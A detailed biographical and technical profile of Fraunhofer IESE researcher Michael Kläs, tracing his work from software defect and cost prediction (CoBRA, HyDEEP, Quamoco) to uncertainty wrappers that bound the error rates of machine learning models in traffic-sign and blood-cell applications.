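# Michael Kläs: from software measurement to dependable AI at Fraunhofer IESE

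## Who is Michael Kläs, and what positions have they held?

Michael Kläs is a German software engineering researcher at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (Fraunhofer IESE), an applied research institute in Kaiserslautern. In their early work, they predicted software defects and development costs and measured software quality. Since 2018 they have published regularly on machine learning, above all on estimating the chance that a model is wrong in a particular case.

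The chance that a model is wrong matters wherever an error can hurt someone. A car that reads traffic signs and a laboratory program that sorts blood cells both depend on models that learn from sample data, and no engineer can promise that such a model will always be right. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, argue that users who know how doubtful a result is can make an informed decision about whether to rely on it. For models that sort things into classes, they define uncertainty as the likelihood that the output is wrong. Kläs looks for dependable estimates of that likelihood, meaning upper bounds that hold at a stated level of statistical confidence. With such a bound, designers could make a car slow down when its sign recognition becomes doubtful, and a technician could check a blood sample by hand when the program's result is doubtful.

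### Fraunhofer IESE

Every dated step of Kläs's research career on public record is connected to Fraunhofer IESE, and the institute's outlook explains much about the work. Fraunhofer IESE is part of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a German applied research organisation. It develops methods for building software and software-based systems, and advises companies on using those methods. The word "experimental" in its name means that it treats the methods as things to test. In its *2013/2014 Annual Report*, the institute promises clients empirical proof that its methods work and stresses "engineering-style principles such as measurability and transparency".

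The institute's topics have changed with the industry. In 2018 it listed Industry 4.0 (the networking of factories), big data and cyber-security. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *Fraunhofer IESE Accelerates Safe and Secure Software Updates for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) describes a current example, Mod2SDV, a project that combines automated safety engineering with virtual testing to shorten development cycles for cars whose functions change through software updates.

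Two Fraunhofer IESE departments matter for Kläs's later work: Data Science, where Kläs works, and Safety Engineering. According to *Dr. Andreas Jedlitschka*, the institute's profile of the Data Science head, that department covers every part of developing a data-driven solution, from spotting where one could help to judging whether it did. Safety Engineering staff study how to show that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. Several of Kläs's papers on machine learning have authors from both departments.

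### Software measurement and learned models

To measure the quality of software, one must first choose something to count. A common choice is defect density, which Kläs, Elberzhager and colleagues (2010) define in *Transparent Combination of Expert and Measurement Data for Defect Prediction* as the number of defects in a product divided by its size. A program of 50,000 lines with 200 defects has a density of four defects per thousand lines. A related measure is test effectiveness, which is the number of defects testers find divided by the number present when they started. If they find 150 of the 200, the test was 75% effective.

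The 200 is hard to establish because nobody knows how many defects a program contains when testing begins. Kläs and colleagues approximate the number by adding the defects found by the test to those found afterwards, in further tests or in use. This gives a reasonable figure, but too late to help a manager decide how much testing to pay for. Software measurement therefore also involves prediction, in which researchers use past projects or the judgement of experienced staff to estimate a quantity that nobody can yet observe. Other qualities, like how easy a program will be to maintain, can't be counted at all, so researchers count things that plausibly affect them, such as duplicated code, and have to defend the connection.

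Despite these problems, ordinary software has one great advantage. A programmer writes down what it should do, first as a specification and then as code, and a tester can compare the two. With a data-driven model, the kind that machine learning produces, an algorithm generalises the behaviour from a sample of data. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, draws two consequences. Engineers can specify the expected behaviour only in part, so they cannot assure that the model will behave as expected in all cases. Inspecting the model doesn't help much either, because its processing structure rarely follows human intuition. For example, a manufacturer can demand that a camera system recognise every stop sign, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are stop signs, which is the main reason to use machine learning for the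 task. Fraunhofer IESE's *Seminar: Safe AI*, a course description for industry, contains much the same argument that sample data take the place of the specification and many established verification methods then work only to a limited extent.

The remaining option is to test the model on data, which brings the engineer back to measurement. Testing on a sample gives an estimate of the model's error rate, and standard statistics give a level of confidence in that estimate. But the estimate holds only for conditions like those in the sample. Kläs gives the example of a model for recognizing valid traffic signs in Germany, as passenger cars encountered them in 2016. The test results would not apply on American roads, and they would also have become outdated in Germany, where more than 40 signs were new, changed or obsolete in 2017 alone. An average error rate also hides differences between images,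 because a blurred or dark picture is harder to classify than a sharp one. The task will be familiar to someone who has spent years estimating how many defects remain in a program, since both require a justified statement about errors that nobody has seen yet.

### Education and career

Kläs studied computer science. According to a short biography on Fraunhofer IESE's course page, *Seminar: Assurance Artificial Intelligence*, they have worked at the institute since finishing their studies, doing applied research and advising companies on software quality and data analysis. The biography does not give the university, the date of the degree or the year they joined.

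Publications show that Kläs was at the institute by 2008. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (Kläs, Nakao and colleagues, 2008) is a case study with an engineer from the Japan Manned Space Systems Corporation. *The Use of Simulation Techniques for Hybrid Software Cost Estimation* (Kläs, Trendowicz and colleagues, 2008) is a long book chapter on predicting the cost of software projects. Kläs had probably arrived some time earlier, since work of this kind takes a while to reach print. The 2010 defect study came out of a T-Mobile International department that tested telecommunications software, and two of its authors worked for Deutsche Telekom. Kläs's early work repeatedly tried out the institute's methods on companies' own projects.

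By January 2014, Kläs had also coordinated Fraunhofer's part in Quamoco, a three-year project on models of software quality. The other research partner was the Technical University of Munich, and the companies involved were Capgemini, itestra, SAP and Siemens. The German research ministry funded the project.

Kläs received a doctorate comparatively late, from the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, which accepted the dissertation, *HyDEEP* (2017), in 2016. Fraunhofer Verlag published it the following year. It presents a method for predicting defects by combining measurement data with expert knowledge, a subject on which Kläs had been publishing since at least 2008. Part of it examines how realistic the uncertainty estimates for these predictions are, a theme that continued in Kläs's later work. The library record lists P. Liggesmeyer, M. Broy and K. Schneider under "person involved",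 without distinguishing supervisors from examiners. Fraunhofer IESE's *2013/2014 Jahresbericht*, the German edition of its annual report, lists Peter Liggesmeyer as the institute's scientific director, alongside Dieter Rombach as executive director. Kläs had also written an article about software quality models with Liggesmeyer and Broy in 2010.

Kläs moved gradually into machine learning. In 2016 Kläs published a conference paper with two co-authors on assessing the quality of big data, extending earlier work on measuring programs to the data they use. In 2018 Kläs published two papers on uncertainty in machine learning, the overview with the German traffic signs and, with Anna Maria Vollmer, a classification of the sources of uncertainty. In the overview, Kläs cited the 2008 cost estimation chapter as an example of a prediction technique that estimates its own uncertainty. Kläs and Sembach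 (2019) introduced the uncertainty wrapper in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-driven Models*. The wrapper is software that surrounds an existing model and adds an uncertainty estimate to each output.

By November 2023 Kläs was in the Data Science department, which they and Lisa Jöckel listed as their affiliation on the blood cell paper. The date of the move is not on record. It may have been a reorganisation more than a change of job, since Adam Trendowicz, a colleague from the cost estimation years, is in the same department.

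### Present role

The institute presents Kläs today as a specialist in safe AI who does research, advises companies and teaches. According to the biography on the two course pages, Kläs currently focuses on finding uses for data-driven innovation and analysing data quality and uncertainty in big data and AI systems. Their earlier responsibilities include building performance indicator systems for companies, evaluating new technologies and developing predictive analytics. Neither page is dated. The *Safe AI* course description refers to a 2024 technical report, so that page dates from 2024 or later, but its biography may be older.

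The page for a four-day course leading to the certificate "Certified Data Scientist Specialized in Assuring Safety" lists Kläs as one of the specialists. The last day covers assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property such as safety. The biography also describes Kläs as a university lecturer and as an expert in standardisation for DIN, the German standards institute, and VDE, the German electrical engineering association. The standards work is better documented than the lecturing. Kläs was deputy chair for DIN SPEC 92005, a document on quantifying uncertainty in machine learning that was published in January 2024. Fraunhofer IESE's article about the document, *DIN SPEC 92005*, gives Kläs's title as "Expert for Safe AI". In it, they admit to being "somewhat biased" in recommending the document.

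It is less certain where Kläs lectures. Researchr's *Michael Klaes*, a profile for the 2023 edition of the software conference PROFES, lists them as affiliated with both Fraunhofer IESE and Konstanz University of Applied Sciences. The blood cell paper from the same autumn lists only Fraunhofer IESE. Kläs may have taught at Konstanz, but nothing connects the lecturing to that university, and the nature of the affiliation is not known. The profile also lists Kläs as a member of the conference's programme committee and a co-author of a short paper on assurance cases for data scientists.

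The institute has extended its work on the subject from German to international standards. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* describes a 30-month project with partners from industry, research and standardisation, which contributes to a planned international specification on uncertainty in AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 25223. The project follows naturally from the German document, but its description does not mention Kläs, and it is unclear whether they take part.

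### Collaborators

Jürgen Münch is the most consistent collaborator in the early work. He was at Fraunhofer IESE in 2008 and 2010 and co-wrote both defect prediction studies and the cost estimation chapter. Frank Elberzhager, also at the institute, worked on the two defect studies. Adam Trendowicz, who co-wrote the 2008 chapter, has a background in cost estimation and took his doctorate at the University of Kaiserslautern on models of project effort and risk. He is now a senior engineer in Data Science, where he focuses on preparing data for machine learning.

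Jens Heidrich wrote a 2009 paper on classifying quality models with Kläs and two others. The paper is listed in Rankless' *Michael Kläs*, an automatically compiled publication list. Heidrich had moved from the University of Kaiserslautern to a senior post at Fraunhofer IESE in 2008. From April 2009 he headed its department for processes and measurement, and then one for measurement, prediction and empirical work until late 2012. He has been a professor in Mainz since October 2023 and still works part-time at the institute.

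The institute's article on DIN SPEC 92005 lists twelve selected publications by its staff on uncertainty in AI models, written between 2018 and 2023, which give a rough picture of Kläs's later work. He is an author of all twelve. Lisa Jöckel is an author of nine, beginning with a 2020 paper on how to build uncertainty wrappers, which makes her his most frequent co-author on the list. Janek Groß and Pascal Gerber have three each, all from 2022 and 2023. Groß was at Fraunhofer IESE when he presented a version of the wrapper for series of related inputs, according to his speaker page for the VERDI workshop. Gerber worked at the institute as a student assistant, joined Safety Engineering in 2021 and moved to Data Science in 2023. He specialises in the part of the wrapper that relates the quality of an input to the risk of error.

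Kläs is the first author of five of the twelve publications, all from 2021 or earlier. Groß, Gerber and Jöckel are first authors on the later ones. In computer science the first author has usually done most of the work, so Kläs may have moved into a more senior, guiding role, though the list doesn't show who supervised whom.

Rasmus Adler contributes safety expertise. He has been at Fraunhofer IESE since 2006 and wrote his doctoral thesis on keeping active safety systems in cars, such as electronic stability control, working after a fault. He later became programme manager for autonomous systems. Of the twelve papers, he co-wrote two, from 2021 and 2022, on how a vehicle should use an uncertainty estimate. Jan Reich, who also co-wrote both, has headed the Safety Engineering department since 2024, according to Automotive IQ's *Jan Reich*.

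## What did Kläs work on before machine learning?

For about ten years before turning to machine learning, Kläs worked on estimating quantities that software managers need to know before anyone can measure them. Kläs's main method from this time, HyDEEP, predicts defects and grew out of CoBRA, an older Fraunhofer IESE method for predicting cost. Kläs also contributed to Quamoco, a much larger project that graded the quality of existing code.

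### Cost estimation with CoBRA

A company can forecast the cost of a software project by fitting a statistical model to its past projects or by asking experienced staff. The statistical model usually needs more past projects than one company has. Experts can manage without such data, but a single expert may be badly biased and a panel takes a lot of time. CoBRA (Cost Estimation, Benchmarking, and Risk Analysis) is a hybrid of the two methods. Fraunhofer IESE developed it in 1996, according to *Estimating the Effort Overhead in Global Software Development* (2014). Briand, El Emam and Bomarius described it in *COBRA* in 1998, ten years before Kläs's first known publication on it.

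The method splits the cost of a project into two parts:

Cost = nominal productivity × size + cost overhead

The first part is the cost of an imaginary project under ideal conditions, with clear goals and a skilled team. Nominal productivity here means the cost per unit of size in such a project, where size can be lines of code or another count. The overhead is the extra cost caused by a real project's imperfections, such as the cost of training a team that lacks the right skills.

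Trendowicz, Heidrich and Münch (2006) explain where the overhead comes from in *Supporting Process Maturation with the Enhanced CoBRA Method*. Experts such as project managers name the factors that drive up costs in their company. They arrange these in a causal model, a diagram of which factors affect cost and which alter the effect of others. For instance, changing requirements raise costs, but less in a team that manages its requirements with discipline. For each factor, the experts estimate the percentage by which its worst case would raise the cost if everything else were ideal. They give a minimum, a most likely and a maximum value, which shows how unsure they are.

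The analyst calculates nominal productivity from past projects. Experts rate each finished project on the factors, and a simulation turns the ratings into an overhead. The analyst removes this overhead from the actual cost and divides the remainder by the project's size. This requires measuring only the size and effort of each project, so CoBRA can work with little data. For a new project, the analyst reverses the calculation to get a probability distribution of the cost. In an example from Trendowicz and colleagues, a project has roughly a 90% chance of overrunning a budget of 900 units. A manager who accepts a 30% risk of overrun has to plan for at least 1,170 units.

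The method's reliance on experts is also its weak point. Trendowicz and colleagues had seen experts disagree about which factors matter most and how strongly they affect cost. In their study at the Japanese company Oki Electric, which Kläs did not co-author, 12 experts assessed 16 past projects, and the first CoBRA model missed the company's accuracy goals. The researchers then used the measurement data to check and revise the model over four rounds. The estimation error fell from 120% to 14%, though part of the fall may come from dropping an outlying project in the first round.

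The 2008 book chapter by Kläs and colleagues addresses the narrower question of how best to run the simulation. CoBRA normally uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every uncertain quantity, calculates the cost, and repeats this until the results form a distribution. Random draws can bunch together by chance. Latin Hypercube sampling reduces this bunching by dividing each distribution into slices of equal probability and drawing from every slice. In the chapter's tests, it improved the simulation's average accuracy by 60% and its efficiency by 77%. Better sampling brings the result closer to the distribution implied by the experts' figures, but it doesn't correct errors in those figures.

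### From cost to defects

*A method for building hybrid defect content and effectiveness models* (Kläs, 2008) applied the idea to defects instead of cost. Kläs is the report's only author, so HyDEEP, the method it describes, is the early method that can most safely be credited to them. It is meant for any quality check, from requirements reviews to tests of the finished system.

In *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness*, Kläs, Nakao and colleagues (2008) explain why companies needed such a method. Some existing techniques for planning inspections required data from more than 100 earlier inspections, which few companies have. Published figures are a poor substitute because the share of defects that a technique finds varies widely between settings. Studies have reported more than 100 factors that influence the number of defects or the success of a check.

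HyDEEP makes two predictions before a check begins. The first is the number of defects in the product:

DC = size × DDbase × (1 + DDIF)

DC is the defect content, the number of defects present when the check starts. Size is the product's size in whatever unit the company uses. DDbase is the base defect density, the number of defects per unit of size in the best case for that company. DDIF, the defect density increase factor, is the relative increase caused by unfavourable conditions such as vague requirements or time pressure.

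The second prediction is the share of those defects that the check will find:

Eff = Effbase × (1 + EIF)

Eff is the effectiveness of the check. Effbase, the base effectiveness, is what the check achieves in the worst case for that company. EIF, the effectiveness increase factor, is the relative improvement due to favourable conditions such as experienced testers. Both formulas start from the lowest expected value, which is the best case for defects and the worst case for effectiveness.

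An example with invented numbers shows how the formulas work together. A product has a size of 100 and a base density of 0.5, so it would contain 50 defects under the best conditions. Actual conditions are somewhat worse and add 20%, bringing the total to 60. The test has a base effectiveness of 0.6, which good testers improve by 30%, to 0.78. The test should find about 47 defects and miss 13. If 13 is too many, the manager can plan a second test. If the testers find only 25, the manager has reason to ask whether the product is unusually good or the test was poor.

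Experts estimate the two increase factors, much as they estimate the overhead in CoBRA. They choose the most important influences and describe four levels for each, from 0 to 3. In the T-Mobile study, one influence was changes to interfaces, the points where parts of a system connect. At level 0, programmers could meet every requirement easily without changing an interface. At level 3, more than 25% of the requirements were very complex because they involved a new or changed interface. Each expert then estimates how much the number of defects found would rise if an influence were at level 3 instead of level 0.

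To use invented numbers again, an expert might expect an increase of at least 10%, most likely 20% and at most 40%. HyDEEP turns these values into a triangular distribution that starts at 10%, peaks at 20% and falls back to zero at 40%. For each influence, it merges the experts' triangles into one distribution and adjusts this to the project's level. The experts try to define the levels so that the effect grows evenly, so a project at level 1 gets about a third of the full increase. Monte Carlo sampling then combines the influences into a distribution for DDIF or EIF, from which the analyst can calculate a range of plausible defect counts. Since no test can find more defects than exist, HyDEEP treats any effectiveness above 100% as 100%.

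The base values come from past projects. For each project, the analyst takes the defect density and effectiveness measured afterwards, calculates DDIF and EIF from the experts' ratings, and solves the two equations for DDbase and Effbase. The median of each value across all past projects is the base value for the next project.

### How well did the predictions work?

The first trial concerned requirements for space software in Japan. The available data did not include missed defects, so the model could not estimate absolute values for defect content and effectiveness separately. Kläs and colleagues still report a mean relative error of 29.6% for its estimates, against 76.5% for the best model without expert knowledge.

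The T-Mobile department had records of both kinds of defects, which allowed a fuller test. The department ran acceptance tests on a product that a subcontractor delivered as a "black box", so nobody there could examine the code. Data existed for ten past releases. Kläs and colleagues measured the size of a release by the number of relevant test cases, which the department knew before testing began. Three of its experts took part throughout, and a fourth filled in two questionnaires. They spent about a day each on naming the influences, estimating their effects and rating the old releases.

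The researchers removed two of the ten releases as outliers before building the model. Both had very few recorded defects, and the experts thought some defects had probably gone undocumented. The researchers then used HyDEEP to predict the defects in each of the remaining eight releases from the other seven, and compared the results with two models that used only data. One took the median number of defects in the past releases and was wrong by 87% on average. The other multiplied the median defect density by the size of the release and was wrong by 40%. HyDEEP was wrong by 30% on average, and its advantage over the density model was statistically significant (p = 0.029).

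The density model, which needs no experts, accounts for most of the improvement over the crudest model. Adding expert judgment reduced the mean error from 40% to 30%, and HyDEEP did better than the density model on seven of the eight releases. All three models were off by more than 130% for one release, labelled E, and T-Mobile's experts could not explain why. Without that release, the mean error would have been about 16% for HyDEEP and 24% for the density model.

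The experts' knowledge made little difference to estimates of test effectiveness. HyDEEP's mean error was 10%, compared with 12% for the data-only model, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Kläs and colleagues suggest that the department's test process was so stable that there was little variation to explain. They also kept only two effectiveness factors in the final model, because adding others did not improve its accuracy on these same releases. Choosing factors this way tends to make a model look more accurate than it is.

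Kläs and colleagues also asked how many past releases a company needs for prediction. To find out, they predicted each release from the ones before it. The error was about 125% with four earlier releases, about 40% with five, and mostly much lower after that. They concluded that a company should have at least five, but called the result preliminary. The release predicted from the first four was E, which the model also predicted poorly when it had seven others to learn from, so the large first error may have more to do with an unusual release than with a shortage of data.

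Eight releases of one product are too few to settle such questions, or to show how well HyDEEP would work at another company. But tests of a method designed for companies with little data will nearly always have this problem.

### Making the uncertainty realistic

Small samples also affect the forecast. HyDEEP and CoBRA both produce a range of possible values, and a 90% range should contain the true value nine times out of ten. Kläs, Trendowicz and colleagues (2011), in *Handling estimation uncertainty with bootstrapping*, argue that the ranges were probably too narrow. The existing methods accounted for uncertainty in the experts' figures but largely ignored uncertainty from an imperfect model. For example, the base density is a median over a handful of past projects, so it depends on which projects are included.

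Their remedy is bootstrapping, a standard statistical technique. The analyst draws past projects at random, putting each back before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Repeating the calculation with many such samples shows how much the forecast depends on which projects the company happened to have. Kläs and colleagues tried this with six estimation models and data from more than sixty projects. The tests showed that the original uncertainty estimates were unrealistic and that bootstrapping improved them significantly. The result became a central part of Kläs's dissertation, *HyDEEP*, which adds bootstrapping to the method.

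Sixty projects is a respectable number for this field, but split across six models it leaves roughly ten each, which is too few to show much about whether one company's ranges are right. A supposed 90% range that contained the true value only 70% of the time would still contain it in at least nine of ten projects about 15% of the time. The evidence is therefore stronger for the general claim that hybrid models were overconfident than for the accuracy of any one model. Bootstrapping also only redraws from projects already in the data, so it can't produce a release like T-Mobile's E for a company that has never had one.

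### Quamoco and the quality of code

Defects are only one part of software quality, since a program can work correctly and still be slow, insecure or hard to change. The ISO/IEC 25010 standard divides quality into characteristics such as reliability and maintainability, but it doesn't give detailed measures for them. Many tools count suspicious patterns in code, but they don't show what the counts mean for quality. The Quamoco project, which ran from 2009 to 2012, aimed to connect such code measurements to the quality characteristics. Its six partners spent 558 person-months on it.

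*Operationalised Product Quality Models and Assessment* (Wagner, Goeb and colleagues, 2015) describes the resulting quality model, which links three main elements. A measure is something that a tool or a person can count. It describes a product factor, an observable property of some part of the program. The product factor affects one or more quality attributes, the abstract qualities in the standard. For example, one measure is the probability that a randomly chosen line of code is a duplicate. It belongs to the product factor "duplication of source code", which makes a program harder to analyse and modify, and so harder to maintain. The project's general-purpose "base model" has 526 measures, most of which come from automatic tools that examine code without running it.

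For example, version 1.2.15 of Log4j, a Java library that records what a program does while it runs, had 415 fields, which are variables that belong to a class. Two of them, or about 0.5%, were unused. The model converts this share into a score between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the values in more than 100 other products, mostly open-source. The score makes up 25% of the product factor for useless fields, which in turn makes up 0.23% of the score for analysability, a part of maintainability. The two unused fields therefore affect less than a thousandth of the analysability score. Experts from the project set these weights by ranking the elements by importance.

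At the top, the model converts the total score into a German school grade from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). The scale follows the strict rules for spelling tests, so even a score of 0.82 out of 1 gets a 6.

To check whether the grades made sense, the researchers compared them with a ranking of five open-source products that nine Java experts, each with at least seven years of experience, had made before Quamoco began. The model matched the experts in placing Checkstyle first, TV-Browser fourth and JabRef last, but ranked Log4j and RSSOwl in the opposite order. The rank correlation was 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. An earlier paper, *The Quamoco Product Quality Modelling and Assessment Approach* (Wagner, Lochmann and colleagues, 2012), reported 0.975 because it rounded the grades, which left Log4j and RSSOwl tied.

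With only five products, a correlation of 0.9 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Five of the 120 possible orderings agree with the experts at least as well as the model's did, so a random ordering would do so about 4% of the time. The 2012 paper also reports a less favourable comparison, in which the model and one company expert ranked five parts of a business system. The correlation was 0.32 for overall quality and 0.67 for maintainability, and neither was statistically significant.

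Two further studies had mixed results. In a program for steel production, the grade improved from 3.63 to 3.17 over four versions in which the developers had worked on quality without using such tools. Eight practitioners who tried the model on software from their own work found its calculations easy to follow and the approach suitable, but were undecided about whether its assessment of that software was valid. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that they could not show conclusively that the base model was valid.

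The model also covers some qualities much better than others. It has 146 product factors for maintainability and 69 for reliability, but only 17 for security and none for usability or compatibility. This is because the chosen tools analyse code, so they can detect duplicated lines but not whether users struggle with a menu or a login procedure works. The nine experts had judged how easy the products were to analyse, how reliable and well structured they were, and how good the craftsmanship was. Their ranking therefore tests the model in areas where it is strong and provides no evidence about security.

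At least 23 people helped build Quamoco's base model, and Stefan Wagner, a software engineering professor in Stuttgart, led the project. Kläs coordinated Fraunhofer's share and otherwise seems to have worked mainly on fitting quality models to their users. A publication list from Johannes Kepler University Linz includes two 2012 reports that Kläs co-wrote on tailoring quality models, and a 2013 paper on checking early whether a model is complete and free of unnecessary parts. Kläs was also the first author of a 2011 paper on adapting such models.

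Adaptation matters because the maker of a car's control unit and the owner of a web shop want different things from their software. In Quamoco's method, users first state their type of product, whose point of view counts and which qualities they care about. A tool helps them choose the existing model that fits best, deletes the parts they don't need, and lists what they still have to add or change. People make those remaining decisions, much as in HyDEEP, where the company's own experts decide which influences belong in the model.

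## How does the uncertainty wrapper work, and how well has it done in tests?

The uncertainty wrapper developed from a classification of the reasons a learned model makes mistakes. Kläs and Vollmer proposed the classification in 2018 and drew it as three nested layers. Later papers call it the onion shell model.

### Three sources of uncertainty

The innermost layer is model fit, which covers the mistakes that remain even when the input is good. A network that recognises traffic signs may make such mistakes because it has too few parameters or was trained on too few pictures of a rare sign. The second layer is input quality. Rain, low sun or dirt on the camera lens makes signs harder to recognise and adds errors beyond those due to model fit. The outer layer is scope compliance, which Kläs defines as the likelihood that a model is working within its intended application scope. A network built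 for German signs may confidently misread signs in another country, even when the picture is clear.

Developers have to handle each layer differently. An ordinary test gives an error rate for model fit. Input quality changes from one picture to the next, so something has to measure it while the car is driving. Test data are of little use for scope compliance because they come from inside the scope.

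In the 2018 report that sets this out, Kläs cites work on software cost as the source of the "hit rate", the share of true values that fall inside the predicted ranges. HyDEEP's forecasts had also raised the question of whether true values fall inside the stated ranges as often as claimed.

The report also explains why it can help to estimate uncertainty outside the model. Knowing that a picture has a low resolution doesn't help a network decide which sign it shows, so training tends to remove that information, even though it helps in judging whether the network's answer is likely to be wrong. Uncertainty estimates that developers derive from the training data can also be too low, because a model usually does better on data it has already seen.

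### From a picture to an estimate

Kläs and Sembach turned the classification into a working design. The wrapper treats the model as a black box, so developers can add it to an existing model without retraining. Developers first choose quality factors, which are properties of the input that plausibly affect the error rate, such as rain, darkness or distance. The car's rain sensor can measure rain, or a second neural network can detect it in the picture, as Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) explain in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*.

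The developers then run the model on a set of training cases and record whether each output was right. An algorithm builds a decision tree from these records. It finds the factor and threshold that best separate right outputs from wrong ones, splits the cases there, and repeats the search within each part. One branch might lead to pictures taken in heavy rain at night, another to pictures taken in dry daylight. The groups at the ends of the branches are called leaves, and the model should be about equally likely to be wrong on each case in a leaf. An engineer can read the tree and object if a split makes no sense.

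The error rates in the training data would be too optimistic because the algorithm chose its splits to fit those cases. The developers therefore sort a separate set of calibration cases into the leaves, count the errors in each leaf, and calculate an upper bound on its true error rate. They prune leaves that contain too few cases for a useful bound.

Training and calibration data can have quite different mixtures of conditions. Gerber and colleagues varied the weather evenly in their training data so that the algorithm had enough examples of rare conditions to learn from. For calibration, they drew weather from ten years of German observations, because a bound for ordinary driving must be calibrated on conditions in their usual proportions.

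While the system is running, the wrapper measures the quality factors, finds the matching leaf and looks up its bound. A separate scope model checks whether the system is being used under the intended conditions, for example by comparing the car's GPS position with the borders of Germany. The wrapper combines the two results into one estimate.

A poster by Kläs and Jöckel, *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, shows three results for a model that has detected a 50 km/h speed limit. In Germany in dry weather, the chance of error is below 0.2%, at a confidence level of 99.99%. With 7 mm of rain per hour, it is below 1.7%. In New York, the wrapper gives a bound of 100%, so the model's output can't be used as evidence of the speed limit.

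### Calculating the bound

Suppose that a leaf contains n calibration cases and the model got k of them wrong. The observed error rate is k/n, but the true rate could be higher and the sample merely lucky. The exact one-sided bound for a confidence level CL is the error rate u at which k or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only 1 − CL:

P(at most k errors in n cases, if the error rate is u) = 1 − CL

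With no errors, this simplifies to:

u = 1 − (1 − CL)^(1/n)

For 200 cases without an error and a confidence level of 99%, u is 1 − 0.01^(1/200), or about 2.3%. Two errors among the 200 would raise the bound to about 4.1%, although the observed error rate would be only 1%. Under the same formula, a bound of 0.2% at 99.99% confidence, as on the poster, requires about 4,600 cases without an error.

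The wrapper papers may use a slightly different bound. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) specifies only a "binomial proportion confidence interval", and there are several kinds. The 2019 paper cites a review of such intervals and a software package that calculates them. The choice of interval matters most in leaves with few cases or few errors.

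A confidence level of 99% means that if the developers repeated the calibration with many fresh samples, the bound for a given leaf would be too low in at most 1% of them. This applies to each leaf separately, so in a tree with 50 leaves, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 40%, which is a good reason to choose 99.9% or 99.99% instead. A bound also describes a whole leaf, so if stickers on signs cause errors and no quality factor measures stickers, a defaced sign gets the same estimate as a clean one.

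Above all, the calibration cases must represent the cases the model will be used on. Kläs and colleagues add that the developers must not have used these data to build the model, and that the labels must be correct. The binomial formula also treats the cases as independent. This is a demanding condition, since ten pictures of the same sign on the same foggy morning are hardly independent.

### Use outside the intended conditions

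The scope model's result enters the calculation as u_scope, the probability that the model is outside its intended scope. Nobody can draw a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and Sembach assume the worst, namely that every output there is wrong. An output can then be right only if the model is within its scope and also makes no error there. Writing u_quality for the bound from the leaf, the combined estimate is:

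u = 1 − (1 − u_quality) × (1 − u_scope)

A leaf bound of 2.3% and a 1% chance of being out of scope give a combined uncertainty u of about 3.3%. If the car is certainly in New York, and therefore out of scope, u_scope is 1 and so is u.

The worst-case assumption is cautious, but it doesn't help developers find u_scope. Checking a GPS position is easy, but noticing that the design of signs has changed or that a new kind of vehicle is blocking the view is much harder. According to Kläs and colleagues, statistics alone usually cannot supply this probability, so developers also need experts' estimates, which should be pessimistic enough for the chosen confidence level. If the experts misjudge it, the total can be wrong even when the leaf bound is sound.

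*Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) describes another approach, SafeML, which collects inputs during operation until there are enough to compare their statistical distribution with that of the training data. If the two distributions differ by more than a threshold, the system can call for a human operator. The original method came without guidance on how many inputs to collect or where to set the threshold. Kläs and colleagues recommend such detectors as a last line of defence, but they doubt that anyone can justify a figure for how much out-of-scope use an advanced detector will catch, because developers have no representative sample of data from outside the scope. Developers can still measure its false alarms on data from inside the scope.

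### Blood cells

Most tests of the wrapper have used traffic scenes, but the blood cell study by Jöckel and colleagues applied it in medicine, where the models made far fewer errors. The study used data from flow cytometry, a technique in which cells pass through a laser beam one by one and give off light signals that depend on their type. Specialists normally classify the cells by hand, drawing boundaries on plots of these signals. The data came from 100 healthy donors, with one blood sample each and roughly 65,000 measured events per sample. The researchers used 33 samples for training, 33 for calibration and 34 for testing.

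Four small neural networks each recognised one cell type: lymphocytes (a group of white blood cells) and three of their subtypes, B cells, T cells and natural killer cells. Each network had its own wrapper, calibrated at 99% confidence. The simplest quality factors were the light signals. Others described an event's surroundings, such as how many similar events the sample contained and whether the network had given neighbouring events the same label. Some wrappers also used the network's output, because a network may be more reliable when it rejects a cell type than when it reports one.

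The researchers compared the variants by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct output). Lower scores are better. The table also gives the score for forecasting the average error rate every time.

| Cell type | Average error rate only | Baseline wrapper | Best wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphocytes | 0.00468 | 0.00311 | 0.00255 |
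| B cells | 0.00182 | 0.00011 | 0.00010 |
| T cells | 0.00097 | 0.00048 | 0.00039 |
| Natural killer cells | 0.00656 | 0.00511 | 0.00429 |

Every wrapper in the table beat the average error rate, so the trees found differences between easy and hard events. Factors based on the surroundings helped with lymphocytes and natural killer cells, but for B and T cells, the light signals and the network's output were enough. Ranking the signals within each sample made the score for natural killer cells worse than the baseline, raising it to about 0.0059. The T cell figures may be unreliable because their published components don't add up to the published scores.

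The wrapper with the best Brier score isn't necessarily the safest choice. For natural killer cells, the wrapper with the best score had an overconfidence of 0.00024. Overconfidence measures how far a wrapper's estimates fall below the observed error rate. A single-tree wrapper with the same factors had a slightly worse Brier score, 0.00438, but less than half the overconfidence.

Jöckel and colleagues also added up the estimates for single events to get a range for the share of each cell type in a sample. Samples with wide ranges tended to be those where the network disagreed with the specialists. In one of these, sample 26, the researchers concluded that the network was right and the manual sorting was wrong. In sample 28, two cell populations overlapped, and only a new blood sample or different markers could have separated them. In sample 18, the network was wrong, and the range was too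 narrow to include the true value.

The researchers suspect that sample 18 shows the independence problem. The calibration data contain 2.3 million events, but these come from only 33 people, and events from one person's blood resemble each other. If none of the 33 had some peculiarity, the exact bound at 99% confidence would only establish that fewer than about 13% of donors have it. The researchers point out that collecting enough blood samples for independent events would be nearly impossible.

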